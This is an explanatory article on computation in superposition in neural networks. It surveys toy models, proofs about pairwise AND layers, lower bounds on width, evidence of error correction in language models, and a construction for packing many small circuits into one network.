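# Computation in superposition: toy models of networks that compute more features than they have neurons

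## Storing features and computing with them

Computation in superposition is a way for a neural network to evaluate more functions of its input than it has neurons, by sharing each neuron among many functions. It depends on the input being sparse, meaning that only a few of the properties, or features, that the network can represent are present at any one time. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Single neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time. Superposition is one proposed explanation. Researchers first described how a layer could store many features in few neurons, and later took up the harder question of how a network could compute with features stored that way.

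### Layers, directions and interference

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, x. Each of its D neurons computes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Most work on this subject uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If W is the weights and b is the biases, the layer's output is a = ReLU(Wx + b). These D numbers are the layer's activations, and together they represent a point in a D-dimensional space.

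A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French". In the simplest models it has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write this as a(x) = φ₁f₁(x) + … + φₘfₘ(x), where f₁ to fₘ are the values of the m features and φ₁ to φₘ are their directions. Trained networks do not always fit this hypothesis. In some language models, for instance, days of the week and months seem to lie on circles.

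Superposition means having more features than dimensions (m > D), so that some feature directions have to overlap. A neuron can respond to two features without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

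A D-dimensional space can hold at most D mutually perpendicular directions. If a small overlap is acceptable, the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with D. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) builds on this fact. The dot product measures the overlap between two directions of unit length, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude. Storing features in almost perpendicular directions causes interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other features sharing its neurons or directions.

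Three features in a plane show how interference behaves. If the directions of features A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of −½. Each feature's readout is the dot product of the activations with its direction, passed through a ReLU.

| Features present | Reading along A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
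| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active, it reconstructs each at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

Whether storing more features than dimensions is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. Suppose one dimension has to store two features, each present independently with probability p. Storing one and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing them in opposite directions and reading each with a ReLU fails only when both are present, and Shi and colleagues put the error at 2p². If each feature is present 1% of the time, this error is fifty times smaller.

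Networks learn such arrangements in training, without anyone building them in. In a 2022 report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and ignored the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, despite the interference between them. Later work defines sparsity as a fixed limit, s, on the number of features active on any one input.

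### Why storage is not computation

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained mostly returns the values it received, and it needs one output neuron for each of the m features to clean up the readings. A large network that unpacked its features this way before every step of calculation would lose the saving in neurons that superposition provides. To compute in superposition, a later layer must use few neurons to compute new values directly from the compressed ones, and leave the results in a form that the next layer can use.

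Interference adds error to a stored feature once, when the feature is read, but it can add error at every step of a computation. For example, a vision network might recognise a car when there are wheels at the bottom of the image (f₁) and windows at the top (f₂). The neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) computes the logical AND of these features, giving 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are in superposition, f₁ and f₂ contain errors. When each is off by up to ε, the AND can be off by 2ε, and an AND of two such results by 4ε. With an initial error of 0.05, the output after four layers can be 0.8 when it should be 0.

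The 2022 report included one small example of computation, in which Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of many sparse, signed inputs. A dedicated circuit needs two ReLU neurons per input, one for each sign. The trained network had fewer neurons than inputs, so inputs shared neurons. In one pattern they found, a neuron serving one output also wrongly excited another, a second neuron pushed the other output below zero, and the final ReLU set the negative value to zero. This is a real case of computation in superposition, but a single function on a toy network doesn't show how the number of neurons must grow with the number of functions.

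Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features can require far more neurons than storing them. A layer can represent m features with a number of neurons proportional to log m. For a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, a network that computes m features needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features come to about 14 neurons for storage and 3,700 for computation, which is still far fewer than one neuron per feature.

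### What makes a feature usable

A layer begins its work with weighted sums, so the natural test of whether a feature is available to the next layer is whether a weighted sum recovers it. The weights of that sum form the feature's read-off vector, r. Hänni and colleagues say that a layer gives features f₁ to fₘ an ε-linear representation if each fₖ has a read-off vector rₖ such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every allowed input x.

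The reading must be accurate on every allowed input, not just on average. This is stricter than the requirement for the 2022 toy models, which apply a ReLU to the reading and minimise expected error, so large errors on rare combinations of features add little to that expected error.

Linear separability, a more familiar standard, requires only that some weighted sum be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. The gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small, and the readings within each group can vary without limit. Suppose two features each count as present when their reading exceeds 0.5. An input with readings of 10 and 0 has only the first feature, while an input with readings of 0.51 and 0.51 has both. A neuron that adds the readings gives the first input a much higher value, although an AND should be higher on the second. A better-designed layer can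 sometimes fix this, but Hänni and colleagues prove that two separable features may have an AND that no further layer makes separable. ε-linear representations avoid this problem when ε is small, because one neuron per feature can read each value accurately enough for the next layer to combine them.

To meet the stricter standard, a layer must be wide enough to keep the overlap between feature directions small. If no two directions overlap by more than μ and s features are active at once, reading each feature along its own direction gives an error of at most sμ. Random directions in D dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√D, so keeping the error under ε takes a D of about s²/ε². Garg and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a width on the order of (s²/ε²) log m is enough for m features. This is close to the best possible, because for a fixed error, any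 choice of directions and read-off vectors needs a width at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(m/s). The required width therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but doubling the number active at once nearly quadruples it.

Sparse recovery needs far fewer dimensions when it isn't restricted to weighted sums. An algorithm that searches, for each input, for a small set of features that explains the activations needs a width of only about s log(m/s), where m is the number of features and s is the number active. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear read-off needs 20,000. A typical transformer language model has 4,096. Both estimates set the unknown constants in their formulas to one, so they are good only for orders of magnitude.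 They do show that activations can contain enough information to recover the features even when the next layer can't read them with a weighted sum.

### Two ways to take a network apart

Toy models come with a list of their features, and trained networks do not. Two families of methods try to supply the missing list.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expresses a network's activations as sparse sums of learned directions, which usually far outnumber the layer's dimensions. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features, but they choose how many the SAE has, so that number is not a count of the features in the network.

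Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Only a few of these parts are needed on any input. The method is meant to find the operations a network performs. According to Shi and colleagues, its largest demonstration so far is on a language model with about 67 million parameters.

### Three theory questions from 2024

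In July 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a long list of projects it had no time to pursue. Three of them, all from team member Lucius Bushnaq, concerned the theory of superposition. The first was to extend the existing framework for computation from boolean variables to real numbers. Apollo itself took up that project within months, but the other two have made less progress.

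Bushnaq's second question was how sparse the features of language models are, and whether theory and measurement could bound their sparsity without assuming that SAEs find the correct features. Every construction in the field needs a small s. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, a later post about packing whole small networks into a large one, says that nobody knows whether real data have the kind of sparsity that would make a network learn such circuits.

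*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) had already introduced metrics that recovered the level of sparsity in synthetic data and could distinguish sparse sums from several other kinds of data. The metrics gave significantly more support for sparse sums of features in language model activations than in control datasets, and activations looked sparsest in the first and final layers. This is decent evidence that some sparse structure exists. But the metrics assess the output of sparse coding, a method closely related to SAEs, so they depend on the kind of assumption Bushnaq wanted to avoid.

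*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a more recent attempt, has the same difficulty. It studied what happens when an SAE uses the wrong number of directions per input. With too few, the SAE blends correlated features, and with too many, it finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. The paper's proxy for the right number was correct on toy models, and in language models it agreed with the setting at which SAEs did best on a separate test, sparse probing. By that measure, most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features, so estimates of s taken from them would be too low. Correcting those estimates this way still requires training SAEs.

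There is reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with known feature directions and found that the learned directions were often substantially wrong. Replacing the SAE's method of picking active features with a careful search did not close the gap, though the same search recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions.

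The width bound of Garg and colleagues comes closer to answering the theoretical half of the request, since it involves no SAE. Solving it for the number of active features, again with constants set to one, gives a maximum of about 40 active at once in a layer of 4,096 dimensions that holds a million features. This maximum applies only if the network needs to read off all million features linearly for every possible combination of active features, which is a strong assumption about a trained model. The proof also covers only values of s that grow no faster than log m. No published work appears to have derived a bound for an actual language model from this result.

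The third question was whether computation in superposition can be detected in the loss landscape. The loss is the error that training reduces, and the landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of the network's parameters. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models with many equivalent parameter settings generalise, describes this landscape near its minimum by a number λ, the learning coefficient. The volume of settings whose loss is within δ of the minimum shrinks like δ^λ as δ shrinks, up to logarithmic factors. With one parameter w, a loss of w² gives λ = ½, and the flatter w⁴ gives λ = ¼. A low coefficient means that a comparatively large volume of settings has almost the minimum loss, and such a network counts as simpler in the theory. The local learning coefficient measures the same property near one particular solution.

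Bushnaq wanted to know whether a network that implements fewer logic gates in superposition has a lower learning coefficient. He also suggested assuming that fewer and simpler circuits do mean a lower coefficient, then asking how a network would have to implement its circuits for this to be true. However, the coefficient is well defined only at a local optimum of the loss, and a hand-built network with small leftover errors may not be at one. Apollo Research described a variant that counts the parameter settings that produce the same outputs. This variant is defined everywhere, but its connection to generalisation is less clear.

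In 2024, Apollo Research left the link between superposed circuits and singular learning theory to future work, and no published result seems to have supplied it since. The nearest result is from 2023, when Chen, Lau and colleagues derived a formula for the loss of the 2022 storage model in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. With two hidden dimensions, they found that arrangements of features as regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Their theory indicates that the local learning coefficients of these polygons determine how the favoured arrangement changes as the amount of training data grows. However, the model only stores features, so it has no gates to count.

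## Proofs about boolean functions

Logic gates on features that are either present or absent are the easiest computations to prove things about. As in the car example, a single neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), computes the AND of two such features, x and y. But m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer with a separate neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

Hänni and colleagues called the task of computing all these ANDs at once "Universal AND", or U-AND. A layer solves U-AND if its activations ε-linearly represent every pairwise AND on every input with at most s active features. They proved that when inputs are sparse, a layer can do this with far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features.

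### Sharing neurons among pairs

In the construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features. Every feature has probability p of connecting to a given neuron, always with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs zero unless at least two of the features it reads are active, in which case it outputs the number of active features it reads minus one. The read-off for a pair of features is the average output of all the neurons that read both.

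Suppose there are 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, a connection probability of 0.1 and three active features. Each neuron reads about 100 features and so helps compute nearly 5,000 ANDs. About 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons read both features of any given pair. The expected read-off depends on how many features of the pair are active.

| Active features in the pair | Output of a neuron that reads the pair | Expected read-off |
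|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, plus 1 if it also reads the third active feature | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| One | The number it reads of the other two active features | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Neither | 1 if it reads two of the three active features, 2 if it reads all three | 0.027 + 0.002 = 0.029 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the other two. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps the readings close to their expected values, with a typical deviation of about 0.04 in the middle row. But the definition requires accuracy on every input. There are about 500 billion ways to choose three active features and a pair that contains exactly one of them, and in a few of these the reading will be far above 0.2 by chance.

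A smaller p reduces the error, since the expected reading in the middle row is (s − 1)p. But each pair has only about Dp² neurons to average over, so D must grow as p shrinks. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√D. Each pair then has about log⁴m neurons at any width, and the error falls in proportion to 1/√D. They need a width on the order of log⁸m/ε², which is polylogarithmic in m (it grows as a power of log m).

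Such a formula grows slowly, but its values are enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the eighth power of log₂ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula taken literally gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. Natural logarithms would reduce this to about 130 billion, and the proof doesn't determine which constant is right. The worked example needs fewer neurons because its p was chosen for convenience. At that size, the theorem's formula with natural logarithms would set p to 0.48 and raise the middle reading to 0.95, which is useless. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows, and a practical estimate needs a separate calculation. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives sharp thresholds for a related problem, in which a single layer of threshold units reads pairwise ANDs from one stored code, and checks them by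 exact simulation.

The theorem's count also includes only neurons, not the 499,500 read-off vectors, although a network that used them all would have to store them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains a toy network on U-AND, treats the read-off as a stand-in for later layers that need a large share of the possible ANDs.

The same method works for ANDs of more than two features. With a bias of −(n − 1), a neuron responds only when n of its features are active, so a layer can represent the ANDs of every group of n features. Sums of ANDs give every other boolean function. For example, x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is present, equals x + y − 2(x AND y). A single layer can in principle represent a whole boolean circuit this way, but a circuit of depth L may need ANDs of up to 2^L features, and the layer's width grows exponentially with L.

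So far each feature has had its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer has to recover them, which it can do by multiplying the read-off vectors into its input weights. Every feature a neuron reads, even an absent one, then adds a small error. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of Õ(√m/ε²) is enough, where Õ hides constants and powers of log m. For a million features, √m is 1,000, which still has to be multiplied by 1/ε² and the hidden factors. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this result, the rate for deep circuits, but the one-layer theorem gives √m.

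### Untrained networks compute ANDs too

The construction above uses carefully chosen weights, which training might not find. Hänni and colleagues also proved that random weights work. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution and the biases are zero, a layer with about 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors, almost certainly gives every pairwise AND an ε-linear representation.

The readout for the AND of x and y takes the average output of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the average output of those where the signs differ. With weights of variance 1 and no other active features, these averages are about 0.80 and 0.33 when x and y are both present, because the weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the opposite-sign ones. When only x is present, both groups average 0.40 and the difference is zero. Rescaling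 the difference gives the AND. Other active features shrink the difference roughly in proportion to 1/√s and add noise, which a wider layer averages out.

A corollary extends this to inputs in superposition. For a fixed number of active features, m can be any fixed power of D, and the error is still about 1/√D. On inputs with exactly s active features, this allows narrower layers than the √m theorem does.

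This result affects how to interpret linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, fitted to predict some property of the input. Researchers often treat a probe's success as evidence that the network represents that property. But if random layers make every pairwise AND readable, a successful probe for "the text is French and mentions a dog" may show only that the network represents the two parts, and later layers need not use the combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) was able to probe language models for XORs of arbitrary concepts.

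They recommend the same caution about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since a direction can explain much of the variance in the activations without playing a part in the computation. The theorem supports this less directly. It proves that a read-off vector exists by building one from the layer's weights, while an SAE learns directions that reconstruct the activations, so it doesn't show that SAEs would pick out unused ANDs. Still, we can't tell from a probe's accuracy or an SAE's reconstruction whether the model uses a feature. We need an intervention, such as changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

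### Correcting errors between layers

Errors can double at each layer of gates in a deep circuit, so Hänni and colleagues add an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. The extra layer reduces the error in existing features without computing new ones.

Each feature gets a random set of about √(D/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. The layer reads off each feature's approximate value and adds it, with the assigned sign, to every neuron in that feature's set. If all the values were exactly 0 or 1, every neuron's total would be a whole number. The layer therefore rounds each total, using a few ReLUs that form a staircase with flat steps at the whole numbers from −2 to 2. A total within ⅓ of the correct whole number is rounded to exactly that number.

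For example, in a network with 10,000 neurons and 20,000 features, four of them active at once, each feature writes to about 50 neurons and each neuron receives values from about 100 features. If each value is off by 0.005 and the signs are random, the errors in a neuron's total add up to about 0.05, which rounding removes. But active features sometimes share a neuron in the new code, which causes new interference. One shared neuron changes a reading by 1/50, or 0.02, so a layer of this size can add more error than it removes. The proof guarantees an improvement only for sufficiently large networks.

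Rounding also limits the number of features. Each neuron receives values from about m/√(sD) features, and the combined error grows with the square root of that number. Since the incoming errors are at least around 1/√D, the total stays below ⅓ only while m is less than about D^1.5, so the width D must be at least about m^(2/3). The full theorem covers circuits with m gates per layer and a depth of up to any fixed power of m. A network of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) with twice as many layers computes such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most s gates active throughout.

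This result is less firmly established than the one-layer theorems. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, and one appendix still contains a note to check whether a bound is correct.

### Do trained networks correct errors?

If trained networks correct errors in a similar way, their output should hardly change when their activations change slightly, then change suddenly once the change in activations is large enough. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found this pattern in GPT-2 small. Each activation vector they examined lay on a plateau, a region within which the output hardly changed. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, which seems right, since small changes could have little effect for many other reasons.

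Later work showed that the plateaus come from training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed one activation into another just after a model's first layer and measured how the output changed. Randomly initialised models had no stable regions. In trained models, the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and larger model size.

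Plateaus alone can't show that a network specifically protects its features. The kind of error correction in the proofs should suppress disturbances in arbitrary directions but let through those along a feature's direction, because these look like real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models. They rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the network changed sharply. Their main candidates for feature directions were average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

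The test compared single directions with mixtures of two. If a network has no special sensitivity to features, its response depends on the squared components of the disturbance. Such a response can single out at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few for superposition. The researchers found a fitted exponent of about 2.3 for the candidate features, against about 2 for random directions and for principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. SAE directions, which they tested in one model, gave a smaller exponent than the candidate features, but still above 2.

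An exponent of 2.3 is a modest effect. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs only about a 5% larger push than either direction alone. But the effect appeared in all six models, and the same method gave exponents above 2 for the true features of a toy model with built-in error correction. I think this is better evidence than the plateaus, because the prediction is specific to features. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody knows the true feature directions of the six models, and a network could protect stored features without computing many functions per neuron.

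*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares activations from real text with synthetic ones that have the same mean and covariance. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, each real activation sat in its own basin, a region that later layers compress, and those layers stretched the space between basins. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared a basin. Synthetic activations began to behave more like real ones as they passed through more layers, which the researchers interpret as error correction spread across the network. Some basins correspond to particular features. In a Llama model, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins along a refusal direction. Moving an activation into the refusal basin at a single position in the text made the model refuse a harmless request. The researchers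 also found basins for English, Chinese and Greek.

### The fewest neurons that can suffice

The constructions show that certain widths are enough. Adler and Shavit (ICLR 2026) proved lower bounds. They showed that computing m′ outputs requires parameters totaling at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits, and therefore at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons.

The proof is a counting argument. A network could output the ANDs of m′ pairs of features in m′! different orders, and each order is a different function. One architecture can compute all of these functions only if each has its own parameter setting. B bits of parameters allow only 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(m′!), or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. If the network has a fixed number of D × D weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, B is proportional to D², so the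 width D must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit imagine that Alice encodes a message as a choice of function and sends Bob only the parameters of a network for that function. Bob runs the network on every input and looks for the function that best matches the outputs. He can identify Alice's function despite the mistakes if the possible functions differ on enough inputs. If most of these functions had short parameter descriptions, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The fraction of mistakes is measured over a special set of inputs, one for each chosen pair, because a network that always output zero could be right most of the time on a more general set.

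Much of this minimum comes from the need to send each result to the right place. The same bound applies to a network that only rearranges its features and computes no logic. If the outputs can be arranged in any way, the proven minimum for networks that make mistakes falls to the order of m′ bits, provided m′ is at most half the number of possible pairs.

The bound implies that a layer of D neurons can compute at most on the order of D²/log D features. Ignoring constants, this is about two million features for a width of 4,096. The number of parameters, which grows as D², is therefore a better guide to how much a network can compute than the number of neurons. A similar limit applies to whole circuits packed into one network.

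Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches their bound. It computes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers, keeping both inputs and outputs in superposition. Its main technique is to assign each AND a random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. The network sends both inputs of the AND to that channel, applies a bias of −1 and a ReLU, and averages the result. It then writes the answer into a new compressed code and rounds away the remaining noise. The outputs are exact, so errors don't accumulate across layers. Small trained networks sometimes develop similar codes.

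Output channels work well when each feature appears in at most about m′^(1/4) ANDs, which is roughly 32 for a million outputs. Features in more ANDs than this would spread over too many neurons. The network instead gives each of these features one random set of neurons and uses the overlaps between sets, much as the U-AND construction does.

The construction's main weakness is that it depends on sparsity. The basic version allows only two active inputs, and allowing s of them multiplies the width by about s2^s log m. With ten active features, s2^s alone exceeds 10,000. But some assumption of sparsity seems unavoidable. According to Adler and Shavit, a single layer that computed such ANDs on unrestricted inputs with substantially fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

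U-AND appears to break the lower bound. A million features have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs, for which the bound's formula, √(m′ log m′), gives about 3.7 million neurons. The U-AND theorem for inputs in superposition gives 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues note that the difference in accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because a reading with an error below ½ becomes exact after rounding.

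The two results concern different tasks. U-AND is one fixed function for any given m, so its network needs no parameters to specify which function to compute. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family, with its parameters selecting the function. In U-AND, the read-off vectors make the selection, and they don't count toward the width. If a later layer needs a particular list of ANDs in a particular order, its weights have to specify that list, and the counting argument applies to those weights.

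## Packing whole circuits into one network

Logic gates give yes-or-no answers, but networks also compute quantities, such as the distance to an object, which may take several layers. In *Circuits in Superposition* (October 2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel took up Apollo Research's question about extending the boolean framework to real numbers. They replaced each gate with an arbitrary small neural network, or circuit, and described how to pack T of these circuits into one larger network.

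### Capacity depends on parameters

Suppose each circuit is d neurons wide and the large network is D neurons wide. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/d circuits would fit. Bushnaq and Mendel claimed that sharing neurons raises this to about D²/(zd²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where z is the largest number of circuits active on any one input. For D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, that is 5,000 circuits instead of 100.

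The squares in this formula are parameter counts, since a layer of the large network has about D² weights and a layer of a circuit has about d². No construction could do much better, because a counting argument like Adler and Shavit's also applies to whole circuits and shows that a network can't implement more distinct operations than it has parameters.

In this construction, the large network's parameters are the sum of T sets, one for each circuit. Parameter decomposition would ideally recover those sets. The activations could be harder to interpret, because a circuit's steps don't need to match the layers of the large network. A researcher who examined one layer might find many half-finished calculations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also designed to find one direction per feature, but a circuit can represent its internal values in other ways.

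The capacity claim still holds, but part of the mathematics behind it was wrong. In the original design, each circuit had its own random set of directions in the large network, and the interference from one layer was small enough that the circuits still worked. A commenter on the post got the same result for one layer but found that the interference grew too much from layer to layer. Bushnaq suggested a different way to embed the circuits, which led to a corrected construction in June 2025.

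Errors grow quickly if nothing suppresses them. Each layer multiplies the error by about √(Td/D), where Td is the total number of circuit neurons per layer and D is the number of neurons per layer in the large network. This factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons per layer than the large network.

### How the corrected construction shares neurons

The corrected construction divides each layer of the large network into d blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on, so neurons from the same circuit never share a network neuron. Each circuit neuron has copies on S network neurons within its block, and averaging the copies recovers its value.

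Neurons from two different circuits share at most one network neuron. Evenly spaced positions make this possible. With S = 5, for example, one circuit could use every seventh neuron and another every eleventh, and two such sequences of five overlap at most once. An active circuit that disturbs another therefore affects only one of the S copies in each average.

The weights between two layers average each circuit's copies, apply that circuit's own weights, and write the results to its copies in the next layer. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of these operations over all T circuits. The copies' positions change at random from layer to layer because, if the same circuits shared neurons in every layer, noise that leaked from an active circuit into its neighbour would tend to leak back.

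The construction also requires every neuron in an idle circuit (one that the current input doesn't use) to output zero, even when the circuit's inputs contain small errors. ReLU neurons with negative biases can meet this requirement.

### How errors return from idle circuits

Suppose a network with D = 10,000 neurons holds 10,000 circuits of width 10, with S = 5 and at most three circuits active at once. The correct values in an active circuit have magnitude about 1. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network could hold only 1,000 circuits.

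The first source of error is overlap. The probability that an idle circuit shares neurons with a given active circuit is about S²d/D, or 2.5%. When they overlap, one of the idle circuit's five copies is wrong, so its reading is off by about 1/S, or 0.2. The mean squared error is the probability times the square of this error, which is d/D. The number of copies, S, cancels out of this average, although having more copies does limit the worst case. With z active circuits, the typical overlap error is about √(zd/D), or 0.055.

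In the first layer, overlap is the only source of error, because the construction can place the input anywhere. From the second layer on, idle circuits also add noise. Their weights are still in the large network's weight matrix, so they process the small errors they have picked up and write the results to their copies in the next layer. Some of those copies are on neurons that an active circuit is using.

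Each of the T idle circuits has a squared error of zd/D and adds about d/D times that to the squared error of an active circuit at layer 2. The total is zTd²/D², so the typical error in an active circuit at layer 2 is √(zTd²/D²), or about 0.17. Each further layer adds about the same squared error, so the typical error at layer l is about √((l−1)zTd²/D²).

| Layer | Typical error in idle circuits | Typical error in active circuits |
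|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.35 |

Error doesn't build up in idle circuits, because their ReLUs set small errors to zero at every layer, leaving only the error from new overlap. This also protects the active circuits, since error can pass only through neurons that some active circuit is using, which in the example are at most 150 of the 10,000. Without the ReLUs' suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about 3.2 per layer and reach 5.5 by the fifth layer.

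### Computing is much more expensive than storing

For typical errors to stay small, zTd²/D² has to be small. Keeping every circuit accurate on every input is harder, because there are many possible combinations of active circuits and some will be unlucky. If the errors behave roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution, the worst case adds a factor of about z log T to the squared error. The number of circuits that fit is then

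T = Õ(D²/(z²d²)).

This has the same dependence on width as the 2024 claim, but z² replaces z.

The formula implies that sharing neurons doesn't always help. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, sharing allows D/(z²d) times as many circuits as separate neurons would. With ten active circuits, the large network would have to be more than 100 times as wide as a circuit before sharing let it fit more circuits.

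The number of features a network can store grows much faster with width than the number of circuits it can compute. A network that only has to store d-dimensional features can hold an estimated e^(D/(8zd))/d of them. With width D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1 active feature, that is about nine trillion features, while the formula for computation gives 62,500 circuits. Doubling the width quadruples the number of circuits and multiplies the number of stored features by more than 30 trillion. The number of features a layer can store is therefore a poor guide to how many independent calculations the network can perform on them.

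### Why toy models need more than one layer

Most toy models of computation in superposition have a single computational layer. Such a model can learn to place its inputs so that the first calculation has no incoming noise, as the construction does. It is not exposed to noise from idle circuits, the largest error in deeper networks, so its solution may fail when another layer uses the results. Researchers can imitate the conditions of a later layer without training a deeper model by adding noise to the inputs of a one-layer model.

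The error calculation also suggests that each circuit should use only a small fraction of the network's neurons. A neuron that passes on an active circuit's signal also passes on noise from other circuits that share it. If each circuit were spread over most of the layer, a few active circuits would make most of the neurons pass on noise that their ReLUs would otherwise suppress.

The prediction is only that each circuit uses few neurons, so neurons in real networks could still be active often. For example, two ReLUs can form the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, and both neurons are active above 1. A network could suppress noise on either flat part. Even the prediction about circuits could fail if other parts of a transformer, such as normalisation or attention, remove noise in some other way.

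### A test with rotations

After correcting the mathematics, researchers tested it by writing a network's weights by hand, and published the results in December 2025. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own randomly chosen angle, five times in a row. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, with six copies of each circuit neuron. It would have held 250 circuits if they had not shared neurons.

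A plain rotation doesn't meet the requirement for idle circuits, because it preserves the size of small errors. Each circuit therefore has an on-indicator, α, which is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is idle. For each coordinate r of the rotated vector, the circuit computes ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α. When α is 1, this equals r, because r is never below −1. When α is 0, it equals zero unless the noise in r exceeds 1.

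Two of the four neurons in each circuit carry the vector, and the other two clean up the on-indicator α by computing ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5). This function returns 0 for α below 0.25 and 1 for α above 0.75, so it removes small errors at each layer.

The test also exposed a problem with the error calculation, which assumed that the weights of different circuits were uncorrelated. All 557 circuits used the same weights for their on-indicators, so interference from these weights would add up instead of averaging out. The researchers handled the average weights separately and added small negative connections to balance them.

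They counted a circuit as working if the error in its vector was less than 1, the error from always guessing the mean.

| Active circuits | Rotations before the average circuit failed | Rotations before the worst circuit failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

No setting met even this low standard for all five rotations. The theory predicted small errors well but badly underestimated large ones. With one active circuit, the adjusted formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations, while the measured error was at least 1.

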